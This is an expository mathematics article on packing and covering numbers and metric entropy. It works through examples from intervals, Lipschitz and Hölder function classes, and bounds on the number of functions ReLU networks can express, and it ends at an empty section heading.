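# Packing and covering numbers as bounds on what neural networks can express

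## What packing and covering numbers measure

Packing numbers and covering numbers measure the size of a set for a given distance ε. The packing number is the largest number of points in the set that all lie more than ε apart. The covering number is the smallest number of balls of radius ε, centred in the set, that together contain it. Both can be finite for a set with infinitely many points, and neither falls as ε shrinks.

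Researchers use these counts to bound how many distinguishable things a neural network can represent. The set might contain every function the network can compute as its weights vary, or every internal state it can reach while it runs. A network with real-valued weights can compute infinitely many functions, but most of them differ negligibly from some other function in the set. Counting only up to a tolerance ε makes the count finite, so researchers can compare it with other finite counts, such as the number of bits in a memory or the number of functions they want the network to imitate.

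The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov introduced the idea in 1956, and its first use was to study expressive power. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, he wanted to know whether functions of three or more variables are compositions of functions of fewer variables, a question close to David Hilbert's thirteenth problem. Clements (1963), in *Entropies of Several Sets of Real Valued Functions*, recounts how Kolmogorov and Anatoli Vitushkin showed that, under certain smoothness conditions, some functions of n variables have no such representation. Their proof relies on calculating how large a set of smooth functions is at tolerance ε.

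### Distance, covers and packings

Packing and covering numbers depend on a metric, which assigns a distance d(x, y) to any two points x and y. This distance is zero only when the points coincide, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality: going from x to y through a third point is never shorter than going directly. For numbers, the usual metric is the absolute difference. For vectors, it may be the Euclidean distance or the largest gap in any one coordinate (the max norm). For functions, a common choice is the sup norm, the largest gap between their values at any input. The L^p norm instead averages the p-th power of the gap and takes the p-th root. The choice matters because two functions that differ sharply only on one tiny interval are far apart in the sup norm but almost identical in L^1.

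An ε-cover of a set is a finite collection of its points such that every point of the set lies within ε of at least one of them. The covering number N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover. An ε-packing is a collection of points of the set in which any two are more than ε apart, and the packing number M(ε) is the size of the largest ε-packing.

For the interval from −1 to 1, the covering number N(0.25) is 4 and the packing number M(0.25) is 8. A ball of radius 0.25 on the line is an interval of length 0.5. Four of them, centred at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75, cover the interval exactly, while three have a total length of only 1.5. For the packing, eight points spread evenly from end to end are about 0.286 apart, which is enough. Nine points would need eight gaps of more than 0.25 each, which would exceed the interval's length of 2.

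The logarithm of a set's covering number is its metric entropy, measured in bits when the base is 2. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (Elbrächter, Perekrestenko and colleagues, 2019) explains it as a code. The sender and receiver agree on a numbered list of the centres of a smallest ε-cover. To describe a point, the sender transmits the number of the nearest centre, which the receiver uses as an approximation with error at most ε. This takes log₂ N(ε) bits, rounded up. For example, covering the interval from −1 to 1 at ε = 0.01 takes 100 balls, so seven bits are enough to describe any point in it to within 0.01.

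### A network as a map from weights to functions

A ReLU network alternates two steps. The first multiplies the input by a weight matrix and adds a bias vector. The second replaces every negative entry with zero (the "rectified linear unit", max(x, 0)). The network skips this second step after the last matrix. Its width W is the size of its largest layer, including input and output. Its depth L is the number of matrix steps, so a network with one hidden layer has depth 2. The weight bound B is the largest absolute value allowed for any weight or bias.

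A small example from Elbrächter and colleagues is the hat function, which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, falls back to 0 at x = 1, and is zero elsewhere. It equals 2ρ(x) − 4ρ(x − 1/2) + 2ρ(x − 1), where ρ is the ReLU. This is a network with three hidden units, so W = 3, L = 2 and B = 4, and the architecture has ten adjustable numbers.

Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks*, distinguish a network's weights from the function they produce. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections and biases, changes the weights but not the function. So does doubling every weight and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving every weight coming out. The goal is to count the function class, the set of all functions the architecture can compute, and counting weight settings overcounts it.

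The weight bound is also necessary. Without it, even the network x ↦ ax, with one free weight, can produce lines of every slope, and no finite number of sup-norm balls covers them all.

### Why the two counts agree up to a factor of two

For any set and any ε,

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

The right-hand inequality holds because a largest ε-packing is also an ε-cover. If some point of the set were more than ε away from every point of the packing, adding it would give a larger packing, which is a contradiction. So the packing is an ε-cover with M(ε) members, and the smallest ε-cover has at most that many.

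The left-hand inequality holds because each ball of an ε-cover contains at most one point of a packing whose points are more than 2ε apart. If two points x and y of the packing lay in the same ball with centre c, the triangle inequality would give d(x, y) ≤ d(x, c) + d(c, y) ≤ 2ε, contradicting their separation. Every point of the packing lies in some ball of the cover, so there must be at least as many balls as points.

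On the interval from −1 to 1, the three numbers at ε = 0.25 are 4, 4 and 8. The first half of the proof also gives a way to build a cover. We pick any point, then any point more than ε from it, then any point more than ε from both, and continue until every point is within ε of a chosen one. The chosen points form a cover, though not usually the smallest one.

The remaining slack is negligible for growth rates on the line, but it can be large for exact values. Aubrun and Szarek's *Metric Entropy and Concentration of Measure in Classical Spaces* gives the example of the surface of a sphere in n dimensions, with distance measured as an angle. At an angle of 60 degrees, the covering number grows like 2^(0.21n). The packing number grows at least that fast and, by a bound due to Rankin, no faster than 2^(0.5n). Its true rate is unknown, and nobody has found packings with a better exponent than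 0.21, which comes from the careless recipe in the previous paragraph.

### Where sources differ

The definitions above are from Ou and Bölcskei. Other authors define these numbers slightly differently, and at least three variations are in use.

Some authors swap the strict and weak inequalities. MLweb's *Covering numbers, epsilon-nets and packing numbers*, an online reference page, uses open balls (balls without their boundary) for covers and requires packed points to be at least ε apart. Some, including MLweb, let the centres of a cover lie outside the set. Kolmogorov's definition, as Clements restates it, has no centres and uses covering sets of diameter at most 2ε. Some describe packings as disjoint balls. If the balls have radius ε/2 and are centred at points of the set, this is almost the same as requiring the points to be ε apart. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics uses balls of radius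 ε and requires them to lie wholly inside the set, which is much stricter.

On the interval from −1 to 1 with ε = 0.25, the conventions give these counts:

| Convention | Covering count | Packing count |
|---|---|---|
| Closed balls with centres in the set; points more than ε apart | 4 | 8 |
| Open balls with centres anywhere; points at least ε apart | 5 | 9 |
| Sets of diameter at most 2ε; points more than ε apart | 4 | 8 |
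| Closed balls with centres anywhere; disjoint balls of radius ε inside the set | 4 | 3 |

The choice of strict or weak inequality changes a count only at special values of ε, where the pieces fit exactly. At those values, M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) can fail if both definitions use weak inequalities. With closed balls and points at least 2ε apart, the interval has a packing of five points but a cover of four balls, because two points exactly 2ε apart can lie at opposite ends of the same closed ball.

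Letting centres lie outside the set can lower the covering number. For example, when ε = 1, a single ball centred at the origin covers the unit circle in the plane, but covering it takes three balls if the centres must lie on the circle. Requiring centres to lie in the set can also give a subset a larger covering number than the set that contains it, since the full disc still needs only one ball.

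Aubrun and Szarek arrange most of these versions in one chain of inequalities, which shows that switching between them changes ε by at most a factor of two. This bound doesn't cover the convention that requires whole balls to lie inside the set. For example, a circle in the plane contains no disc of any size, so its count under that convention is zero at every ε. Papers also use different bases for the logarithm, which only rescales the entropy (one natural unit is about 1.44 bits).

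### Counting by volume

One can find the packing and covering numbers of an interval by hand. In higher dimensions, the standard method is to compare volumes. It relies only on the fact that enlarging a d-dimensional shape by a factor c multiplies its volume by c^d, and it works for balls in any norm.

Let the set be a ball of radius r in d dimensions. Suppose N balls of radius ε cover it. Their total volume must be at least that of the big ball, so N·ε^d ≥ r^d, which gives N ≥ (r/ε)^d. Now take a packing of M points in the same ball and put a ball of radius ε/2 around each. These small balls are disjoint, since their centres are more than ε apart. Some may stick out of the big ball, but never by more than ε/2, so they all fit into a ball of radius r + ε/2. Hence M·(ε/2)^d ≤ (r + ε/2)^d. Dividing, and putting the packing-covering inequality in the middle, one gets

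(r/ε)^d ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε) ≤ (1 + 2r/ε)^d.

The same two steps work for any bounded set S. Its covering number is at least the volume of S divided by the volume of a ball of radius ε. Its packing number is at most the volume of S thickened by ε/2 on all sides, divided by the volume of a ball of radius ε/2. When S is a ball, these bounds reduce to the formula above.

For a ball with r = 1 in ten dimensions at ε = 0.1, the lower bound is 10^10 and the upper bound is 21^10, or about 1.7 × 10^13. In bits, the range is 33.2 to 43.9. The bounds differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but not because they were derived carelessly. In the max norm, where the "ball" is a cube, both numbers can be computed exactly. A grid of ten balls along each axis covers the cube, and the lower bound rules out anything smaller, so N(0.1) = 10^10. Each axis has room for twenty points more than 0.1 apart, so M(0.1)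 = 20^10, or about 1.02 × 10^13. The covering number equals the lower bound, and the packing number is close to the upper bound. Their ratio is 2^10, which is the factor of two in ε raised to the power of the dimension.

For a flat set, the general version gives a useful upper bound but not a useful lower bound. A segment of length 2 in the plane has zero area, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound uses the area of the thickened segment, which is positive. At ε = 0.1 this bound allows at most 26 points, and the true packing number is 20. Both figures are about what one expects of a line, and far below the hundreds expected for a two-dimensional set of similar extent.

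### Why the dimension sits in the exponent

The count grows exponentially with dimension. If describing one coordinate to the desired accuracy takes ten positions, describing d coordinates takes 10^d. Halving ε doubles the number of positions per coordinate, which multiplies the count by 2^d. The entropy is roughly d log₂(r/ε) bits, so halving ε adds only about d bits. BERT-base, an early transformer language model, represents each token by a vector with 768 coordinates. A ball in 768 dimensions, with ε a tenth of its radius, has between 10^768 and 21^768 distinguishable points, which corresponds to between 2,551 and 3,374 bits of entropy.

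Packing and covering numbers can also be used to define dimension. The box-counting dimension of a set is the limit of log N(ε) / log(1/ε) as ε goes to zero. For a ball, the lower volume bound gives d·log(r/ε) / log(1/ε), which tends to d, as does the upper bound, so the limit is d. The radius and any factor of two from the conventions don't affect the limit. The segment in the plane has box-counting dimension 1, although the plane has dimension 2.

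The dimension need not be a whole number. The Cantor set is what remains of the interval [0, 1] after removing its middle third, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. After n rounds there are 2^n pieces of length 3^(−n), so covering the set at ε = 3^(−n) takes on the order of 2^n balls, and the dimension is log 2 / log 3, about 0.63.

For large sets of functions the limit is infinite. The entropy of a class of smooth functions, for example, grows like a power of 1/ε, faster than any multiple of log(1/ε), so one has to use the entropy itself instead of the limit.

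### Covers under Lipschitz maps

A set that is hard to cover directly is often the image of an easier set. For example, the functions a network can compute are the image of its possible weights, and the outputs of a language model are the image of its prompts. A map f has Lipschitz constant K if the distance between f(x) and f(y) is at most K times the distance between x and y.

Suppose x₁, …, x_N is an ε-cover of the inputs. Any output is f(x) for some input x, and x lies within ε of some x_i, so f(x) lies within Kε of f(x_i). The images f(x₁), …, f(x_N) are therefore a Kε-cover of the outputs. Covering the inputs at tolerance δ/K is enough to cover the outputs at tolerance δ.

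Elbrächter and colleagues work through the family of functions f(x) = 1 − e^(−θx), where x and the parameter θ both lie between 0 and 1. Changing θ changes the function by at most the same amount in the sup norm, so the Lipschitz constant K is 1. The fifty values θ = 0.01, 0.03, ..., 0.99 cover the parameter interval at ε = 0.01, so the corresponding fifty functions cover the family at ε = 0.01. A packing gives a lower bound. At x = 1 the functions take all values from 0 to about 0.632, so the family contains 32 functions that are more than 0.02 apart, and the covering number at 0.01 is at least 32. The gap between 32 and 50 arises because K is a worst-case constant applied to the whole interval. The function changes as fast as θ near θ = 0 but only 0.37 times as fast near θ = 1, where the grid is finer than necessary.

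Ou and Bölcskei show that if two ReLU networks share an architecture of width W and depth L, have weights of magnitude at most B, and differ by at most δ in each weight, their functions on the unit cube differ by at most L(W+1)^L B^(L−1) times δ. For networks of the hat function's size (W = 3, L = 2, B = 4), the constant multiplying δ is 128. Rounding each of the ten weights to one of 51,200 values is then enough to specify any function of that architecture to within 0.01, which takes 157 bits. Researchers have also used this kind of rounding to bound the entropy of much larger network classes. Because depth appears as an exponent in the constant, the argument requires very fine rounding for deep networks.

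These arguments require a bounded set of inputs, and transformers add a second reason for the requirement. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) point out that self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, has a finite Lipschitz constant only on inputs of limited size. Within such a limit, they use a cover of the possible prompts to bound the number of distinct outputs that prompts can produce.

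Lipschitz maps give only upper bounds. A constant map, for example, satisfies the Lipschitz condition for every K, but its image is a single point. A lower bound would require the reverse guarantee, that distant inputs have distant outputs, which fails for networks whenever two different weight settings compute the same function.

### Which count proves what

Covers give upper bounds on capacity, and packings give lower bounds. Any cover with 1,000 members proves that the covering number is at most 1,000. Proving that it is at least 1,000 by studying covers would require ruling out every possible choice of 999 centres. Finding 1,000 points more than 2ε apart avoids this, because the packing-covering inequality then implies that the covering number at scale ε is at least 1,000.

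In practice, lower bounds are harder to prove. Ou and Bölcskei remark that earlier work gave upper bounds on the covering numbers of ReLU networks, typically by rounding weights, but that they knew of no explicit lower bounds. They prove a lower bound by constructing a packing of functions that the networks can compute.

An impossibility proof usually needs both counts, a packing number for a lower bound and a covering number for an upper bound. Suppose a device has S possible states, each standing for one output, and has an output within ε of every target in some set. Two targets more than 2ε apart cannot share an output, by the triangle inequality, so S is at least M(2ε) for the set of targets. This holds even when the outputs are not in the target set, which is usual when a network approximates smooth functions that it cannot compute exactly. If the upper bound on S from a cover is smaller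 than M(2ε), some target has no output within ε.

By the volume argument, covering the ten-dimensional unit ball at ε = 0.1 takes at least 10^10 points, wherever the centres are placed. A 32-bit register has only about 4.3 × 10^9 states, so whatever code one chooses, some point of the ball lies more than 0.1 from every point the register can represent. With 44 bits, there is a code that covers the whole ball to within 0.1.

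*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a packing number as an upper bound on the number of prompts that a language model can distinguish, which seems to reverse its usual role. The bound actually comes from the paper's assumption of finite precision, under which the space of prompts is divided into small cubes of side ε and the model behaves identically on all prompts within a cube. The cubes cover the space, so the number of different behaviours cannot exceed the number of cubes. Packing alone would not give this bound, because two prompts in neighbouring cubes can be much closer together than ε and still produce different text. Apart from a layer of cubes at the boundary, though, the packing number and the number of cubes are nearly equal, and the volume bound (1 + 2r/ε)^d is a fair estimate of either.

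## Counting smooth functions

The volume argument works for sets with finitely many coordinates, but most sets of functions have infinitely many, so one has to build the packing and the cover directly. The standard first case is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions on [0, 1], whose values at any two inputs differ by at most the distance between those inputs. This set includes every constant function, so no finite number of sup-norm balls covers it. Requiring f(0) = 0 removes that problem.

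The calculations for smoothness classes go back to Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov's *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (1959). ε-entropy is metric entropy, and ε-capacity is the logarithm of a packing number.

### Zigzags on an interval

Consider a zigzag function on the unit interval that starts at 0 and, on each of n steps of length h = 1/n, rises or falls linearly by h. Its slope on each step is 1 or −1, so it is 1-Lipschitz. There are 2^n such zigzags. Any two different zigzags agree until the first step where one rises and the other falls. They are 2h apart at the end of that step, so their sup distance is at least 2h.

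With h = 0.1, this gives 2^10 = 1,024 functions at least 0.2 apart. With h = 0.01, it gives 2^100 functions, about 1.27 × 10^30, at least 0.02 apart. Reducing the distance tenfold raises the count to the tenth power. The zigzags form a packing at any tolerance below 2h, so the packing-covering inequality gives N(ε) ≥ 2^n for every ε below h.

The same zigzags also form a cover of radius h, because for any f in the set we can build a zigzag that stays within h of it. If the two are within h of each other at the start of a step, f finishes the step within 2h of the zigzag's starting height, since f moves by at most h. The zigzag goes up if f finishes above that height and down otherwise, so the two finish within h of each other. They also stay that close during the step. While the zigzag rises at slope 1, f cannot rise faster, so f minus the zigzag never increases. This difference starts at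 most h and ends at least −h, so it stays between those values throughout.

The count becomes exact if the approximating function stays flat on the first step, where f is within h of zero, and starts zigzagging on the second. The cover then has 2^(n−1) functions. No smaller cover works, because the 2^(n−1) zigzags with n − 1 steps are at least 2/(n−1) apart, which is more than 2/n, so no ball of radius 1/n contains two of them. Hence N(1/n) = 2^(n−1), which gives N(0.1) = 512 and N(0.05) = 524,288.

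The packing number at 0.1 is also 524,288. There are 2^19 = 524,288 zigzags with 19 steps, and they are about 0.105 apart, so the packing number is at least that large. Since M(0.1) ≤ N(0.05), it is no larger. The covering number at ε = 0.1 is 512, or 9 bits, while the packing number is 1,024 times larger, or 19 bits. The packing number at ε can be as large as the covering number at ε/2, and for functions on an interval, halving ε roughly doubles the number of bits.

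Following the function step by step also takes fewer bits than recording its height at every grid point. At ε = 0.01, a height between −1 and 1 takes about 6.6 bits, so 100 grid points would take about 660. The zigzag code needs 99, because each height is close to the previous one and a single bit is enough to record whether the next step is up or down. Without the condition f(0) = 0, the code must also record a starting height, which takes few bits if the functions stay within a fixed range. If their values lie between 0 and 1, fifty starting heights are enough at ε = 0.01, which adds fewer than six bits.

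### Bumps on a grid of cubes

Zigzags don't extend easily to functions of several variables, because a function on a square must return to the same height around every closed loop. A construction with bumps avoids this problem. It divides the D-dimensional unit cube into small cubes of side h and places a tent on each one. The tent's height at any point is the max-norm distance to the nearest face of its small cube, so it is zero on the faces and h/2 at the centre. Every choice of signs for the tents gives a 1-Lipschitz function, and two different choices differ by h at the centre of some cube.

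The number of small cubes, h^(−D), grows exponentially with the dimension D. With h = 0.1 there are 10 tents on the interval, 100 on the square and 1,000 on the three-dimensional cube, which give 2^10, 2^100 and 2^1000 functions at least 0.1 apart. Elbrächter and colleagues state that, in general, the metric entropy of the functions with Lipschitz constant K is of order (K/ε)^D.

Smoothness limits how tall a bump of a given width can be. Suppose D = 1 and the slope of the function can change at a rate of at most 1, which is the case s = 2. A bump of width h must start and end with slope zero. Over the first quarter of its width the slope can climb to h/4, and over the second quarter it must fall back to zero, so the bump can rise to h²/16. At h = 0.1 its height is 0.000625, whereas a tent of the same width has height 0.05.

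The ten bumps still give 1,024 functions, but they are only 0.00125 apart. Lipschitz zigzags that far apart can have 1,600 steps, which gives 2^1600 functions. The smoother class is much smaller at the same tolerance.

For general s, we shrink a fixed smooth bump to width h and multiply its height by h^s. Each differentiation divides the size by h, so the derivatives of order s stay the same size as those of the original bump, and the lower ones get smaller. For the bumps to be about ε high, h must be about ε^(1/s), which gives about ε^(−D/s) cubes. Each cube contributes one bit, so the metric entropy is at least a constant times ε^(−D/s).

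A cover gives a matching upper bound. For s = 2 and D = 1, we divide the interval into steps of length h, then round the value of f at the middle of each step to a multiple of 2h² and its slope there to a multiple of 2h. The line with this rounded value and slope at the midpoint is within 1.625h² of f on that step.

The next value is already nearly known, because the current value and slope predict it to within 2.5h². After rounding, at most four values and three slopes are possible, so each move takes log₂ 12 bits, or about 3.6. With h = 0.01 the whole code takes about 375 bits, including 20 for the first value and slope. At the same tolerance the Lipschitz class needs more than 6,000 bits. (The coded functions jump between steps, so they lie outside the class. Moving the centres inside costs at most a factor of two in ε.)

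In D dimensions, the code records all derivatives of order below s in each cube, and it visits the cubes in an order where each one after the first touches an earlier one. The number of bits per cube depends on D and s but not on ε. The metric entropy of the Hölder class is therefore bounded above and below by constant multiples of ε^(−D/s). The ratio D/s also appears in the network error bounds in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026).

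### Average distance and the Gilbert-Varshamov bound

In L^1, sign patterns that differ in only a few places give nearly identical functions. With h = 0.01 on the interval, each tent has an area of 0.000025, so two sign patterns that differ in one place are 0.00005 apart in L^1, while their sup distance is 0.01, or 200 times larger. A useful L^1 packing therefore requires sign patterns that differ pairwise in at least a constant fraction of places.

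The Gilbert-Varshamov bound guarantees exponentially many such patterns. It comes from coding theory, where codewords must be far apart so that a receiver can correct errors. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes trace it to papers by Edgar Gilbert (1952) and Rom Varshamov (1957).

The proof is a greedy construction that starts with all 2^m patterns of m signs. Each round picks one of the remaining patterns and deletes every pattern that differs from it in at most r places, until none remain. If V patterns lie within r places of a given one, each round deletes at most V, so the construction picks at least 2^m / V patterns, any two of which differ in more than r places.

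We still need to bound V. If we toss m coins, each with probability p = r/m ≤ 1/2 of landing heads, any particular outcome with at most r heads has probability at least p^r (1−p)^(m−r). There are V such outcomes and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so V is at most 1 / (p^r (1−p)^(m−r)). For r = m/4 this is about 1.755^m. The construction therefore yields at least (2/1.755)^m patterns, or about 2^(0.189m), any two of which differ in more than a quarter of their places.

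For m = 100, counting V exactly gives about 3.5 million patterns. The corresponding sums of tents are at least 0.0013 apart in L^1, and no two sums of these tents are more than 0.005 apart. For general h, the construction gives at least 2^(0.189/h) functions more than h/8 apart, so the entropy in L^1 is still at least of order 1/ε, with the same exponent but a worse constant.

This argument also works in D dimensions with smoother bumps, since functions whose bump patterns differ on a constant fraction of the cubes have L^1 distance of order h^s. On the unit cube, the L^p distance lies between the L^1 and sup distances, so the entropy is of order ε^(−D/s) for every p from 1 to infinity.

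Choosing the patterns at random gives another proof. Two patterns chosen by fair coin flips differ in about m/2 places, and the probability that they differ in far fewer falls exponentially with m. If the number of patterns isn't too large, the chance that some pair is too close is below 1, so some choice has no close pairs. Atlas' *Lemma 5.12*, based on Philippe Rigollet's *High Dimensional Statistics*, uses this method to get at least e^(γ²m/2) patterns, every two of which differ in at least (1/2 − γ)m places. With m = 100 and γ = 1/4 it guarantees 23 patterns, far fewer than the greedy construction, but the number still grows exponentially with m.

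In *Lecture 13* of a course on machine learning theory, Kandasamy, Pickens and Shimizu (2023) use a version with 2^(m/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least m/8 places. They combine it with tents to bound how accurately any method can learn a Lipschitz function from examples.

### How the counts grow

The table compares the entropy in bits of two sets. The first is the ten-dimensional cube [−1, 1]¹⁰ under the max norm. The second is the set of 1-Lipschitz functions f on [0, 1] with f(0) = 0, under the sup norm.

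| Tolerance ε | Ten-dimensional cube | Lipschitz functions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.2 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 43.2 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 66.4 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 99.7 | 999 |

Halving ε multiplies the cube's covering number by 2^10. For the Lipschitz functions, it roughly doubles the number of bits, which squares the covering number. The Lipschitz class has the smaller covering number at coarse tolerances and overtakes the cube only when ε falls below about 1/60. It eventually overtakes any finite-dimensional set, though at a smaller tolerance if the dimension is large.

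For the Hölder class, halving ε multiplies the number of bits by 2^(D/s). Equivalently, Elbrächter and colleagues show that the worst-case error of a code of ℓ bits shrinks roughly like ℓ^(−γ), where γ is s/D for these classes. For functions of ten variables, halving the error takes about 1,024 times as many bits if the functions are Lipschitz (s = 1), but only about twice as many if s = 10.

The entropy of some infinite-dimensional sets grows much more slowly as ε shrinks. One example is the set of functions on the unit disc in the complex plane that extend analytically, with a fixed bound, to a larger disc of radius r. The textbook *Information Theory From Coding to Learning* (2025) credits Vitushkin with showing that the entropy of this set is of order (log 1/ε)². The k-th power series coefficient of each function shrinks at least as fast as r^(−k), so only about log(1/ε) coefficients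 matter at tolerance ε, and each takes at most about log(1/ε) bits.

### Why some functions do not decompose

Kolmogorov's question about compositions amounts to comparing these growth rates. In the 1950s, he and Vladimir Arnold showed that sums and compositions of continuous functions of one variable can produce every continuous function of several variables. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result for smooth functions, because the one-variable functions in their construction can be very rough.

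The textbook gives a short example. Suppose that every 1-Lipschitz function f(x, y, z) from the unit cube to [0, 1] had the form g(h₁(x, y), h₂(y, z)), where g, h₁ and h₂ are 1-Lipschitz functions of two variables that also take values in [0, 1]. Covering the two-variable functions at tolerance ε takes 2^(C/ε²) functions for some constant C. Replacing g, h₁ and h₂ by their nearest members of the cover changes the output by at most 2ε, because the errors in h₁ and h₂ contribute at most ε, since g is 1-Lipschitz, and the error in g adds at most another ε.

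The compositions of cover members, of which there are at most 2^(3C/ε²), would then cover all the three-variable functions at tolerance 2ε. But by the tent construction, a cover at this tolerance needs at least 2^(c/ε³) functions for some constant c > 0. When ε is small enough, c/ε³ exceeds 3C/ε², which is a contradiction. Some 1-Lipschitz function of three variables therefore has no such form.

In general, when D/s is greater than D′/s′, some functions of D variables with smoothness s are not compositions of any finite number of functions of D′ variables with smoothness s′. Vitushkin's original proof was much longer than Kolmogorov's, which compares entropies.

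## Counting the functions a ReLU network can represent

At fine tolerances ε, the functions that one ReLU architecture can compute form a much smaller set than the Lipschitz or Hölder functions. A finite list of weights determines each network's function, so halving ε adds a roughly fixed number of bits to the function's description, as it does for a point in a finite-dimensional ball.

Ou and Bölcskei bound the size of this set from both sides. They take all ReLU networks with d inputs, one output, width at most W, depth at most L and weights of magnitude at most B, where B is at least 1, and they measure distance on the unit cube. For every ε below 1/2,

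c·W²L·log₂((W+1)^L B^L / ε) ≤ log₂ N(ε) ≤ C·W²L·log₂((W+1)^L B^L / ε),

where c and C are fixed numbers that do not depend on the network. The upper bound holds for every size, and the lower bound needs W and L to be at least 60. Both hold in the sup norm and in every L^p norm.

The factor W²L is roughly the number of weights, and the logarithm is roughly the number of bits needed for each weight. Written out, the logarithm is L·log₂(W+1) + L·log₂ B + log₂(1/ε). Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights and about doubles the bits needed for each one, so the entropy roughly quadruples.

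### Rounding the weights

The cover in the upper bound consists of networks whose weights are all multiples of 2^(−b). To choose b, we use the earlier bound, which shows that changing every weight by at most δ moves the output by at most L(W+1)^L B^(L−1)·δ.

Each unit adds up at most W numbers, each multiplied by at most B, plus a bias of at most B. A layer can therefore enlarge the largest entry by at most a factor of (W+1)B, counting the largest entry as at least 1. The inputs are at most 1, so after j − 1 layers no entry exceeds ((W+1)B)^(j−1). If only the weights and biases of layer j change, each by at most δ, then each of its units changes by at most (W+1)δ · ((W+1)B)^(j−1). The remaining L − j layers amplify this difference by at most WB each, since the ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so the output changes by at most (W+1)^L B^(L−1)·δ. By the triangle inequality,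 changing all L layers one at a time changes the output by at most L(W+1)^L B^(L−1)·δ.

A ReLU network's sensitivity to its weights can grow exponentially with depth. For example, a network with one input, every weight equal to 1 and every bias equal to 0 outputs W^(L−1) at x = 1, which is 10^198 when W = L = 100. Lowering every weight by a tiny δ lowers the output by about L·W^(L−1)·δ, and at this size the general bound is only about 270 times larger. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues prove a general version in *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond*. If the weight matrices and bias vectors have Euclidean norm at most r, the largest possible change in the output per unit change in the weights lies between constant multiples of L·r^(L−1) and W·L²·r^(L−1).

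The growth disappears under a stricter limit on the weights. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) runs the layer-by-layer argument with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. If no weight matrix has a spectral norm above 1, the exponential factor equals 1. Limiting individual entries is much weaker, since a W × W matrix of ones has spectral norm W. *Approximation and Estimation for High-Dimensional Deep Learning Networks* (Barron and Klusowski, 2018) uses limits on weight norms to build covers out of sparse networks.

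With only the entry bound B, the argument continues as follows. Rounding each weight toward zero changes it by less than 2^(−b) and keeps it within B, so the rounded network still belongs to the class. The output moves by at most ε if we take

b = log₂(L(W+1)^L B^(L−1) / ε), rounded up.

Each weight in a rounded network has at most 2·2^b·B + 1 possible values, and the network has at most L(W² + W) weights and biases. The entropy is at most the number of weights times the bits per weight. Ou and Bölcskei also count every smaller architecture and loosen the bound to simplify it, which gives C = 30.

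### A network with a million weights

A network with 100 inputs and W = L = 100 has 1,000,001 weights and biases. With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the term L·log₂(W+1) comes to 665.8 bits, and the factors L and 1/ε add 6.6 bits each, so b = 680. The sign takes one more bit, for a total of 681 bits per weight and 681 million bits for the network, or 85 megabytes. Shallower and narrower networks don't need to be counted separately, because the full-sized network can reproduce them with some weights set to 0, 1 or −1.

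At this size, tightening the tolerance from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.000001 adds only 13 bits to each weight, an increase of 2%. Nearly all of the 681 bits per weight come from depth and width, because the class contains functions with values around 10^198 and the cover has to match even those to within 0.01.

### Packing piecewise linear functions

For the lower bound, Ou and Bölcskei look for many networks that are far apart, and functions of one variable are enough. A network with d inputs can ignore all but the first by giving the others zero weight. The L^1 distance between two such functions is the same on the unit cube as on the interval, and no L^p distance on the cube is smaller than the L^1 distance. A packing in L^1 on [0, 1] is therefore also a packing in L^p on [0, 1]^d for every d and every p.

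The packing consists of all the piecewise linear functions that start at height 0, are linear on each of n equal steps of the interval, and end each step at one of M + 1 evenly spaced levels between 0 and E. Two different functions agree up to some breakpoint and differ by at least E/M at the next one, so the region between them on that step is a triangle of area at least E/(2Mn). If E is larger than 4εn and M is E/(4εn), rounded up, this area is greater than ε. The packing has at least M^n members, so the base-2 logarithm of its size is at least n·log₂(E/(4εn)).

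Each breakpoint adds the number of bits needed to specify one height. A large packing needs many breakpoints and a large maximum height E, and the networks must be able to represent functions with both.

The breakpoints come from an earlier result by Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei. Networks of width 20u and depth 30v, with weights of at most 1, can represent every piecewise linear function with u²v evenly spaced breakpoints on [0, 1] whose height is at most 1/(C′(u²v)^10), where the constant C′ is at most 100,000. The permitted heights are tiny, but the number of breakpoints is proportional to W²L, or about one per 24,000 weights.

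To enlarge the heights, the proof adds another 30v layers that only multiply. A layer can hold W/2 copies of the positive part of a number and W/2 copies of its negative part. The next layer adds up the copies with weight B, which multiplies the number by BW/2. Raising the weights in the original layers from 1 to B also increases the heights. Together, these changes multiply the heights by B^(60v)·(10u)^(30v).

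Setting u = ⌊W/20⌋ and v = ⌊L/60⌋ uses up the available width and depth and gives on the order of W²L breakpoints. Since log E is now of order L·log(BW), each breakpoint contributes on the order of L·log(BW) + log(1/ε) bits. The total matches the upper bound up to a constant factor.

### What "tight" means here

The constant in the lower bound is c = 1/92,160,000. For the network with a million weights, the theorem's upper bound is about 20 billion bits and its lower bound is 7.3 bits. The lower bound guarantees only about 157 distinguishable functions.

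Ou and Bölcskei chose the constants for convenience, and an earlier line of their proof gives a larger lower bound. With W = L = 100, u = 5 and v = 1, so the packing uses 24 steps with about 105 bits each, or about 2,500 bits. Rounding down leaves much of the network unused at this size. For large W and L with B = 1, the same line of the proof gives roughly W²L²·log₂ W / 48,000, which is still far below the upper bound.

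The bounds are tight to within a factor of 30 × 92,160,000, or about 2.8 billion, however large the network and however small ε. They therefore determine how the entropy grows with width, depth, weight size and accuracy, but not how many bits a particular network needs. Storing the example in 32-bit numbers takes 32 million bits, and a lower bound of 2,500 bits cannot show that this is too few to represent every function in the class.

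### Fewer weights, or coarser ones

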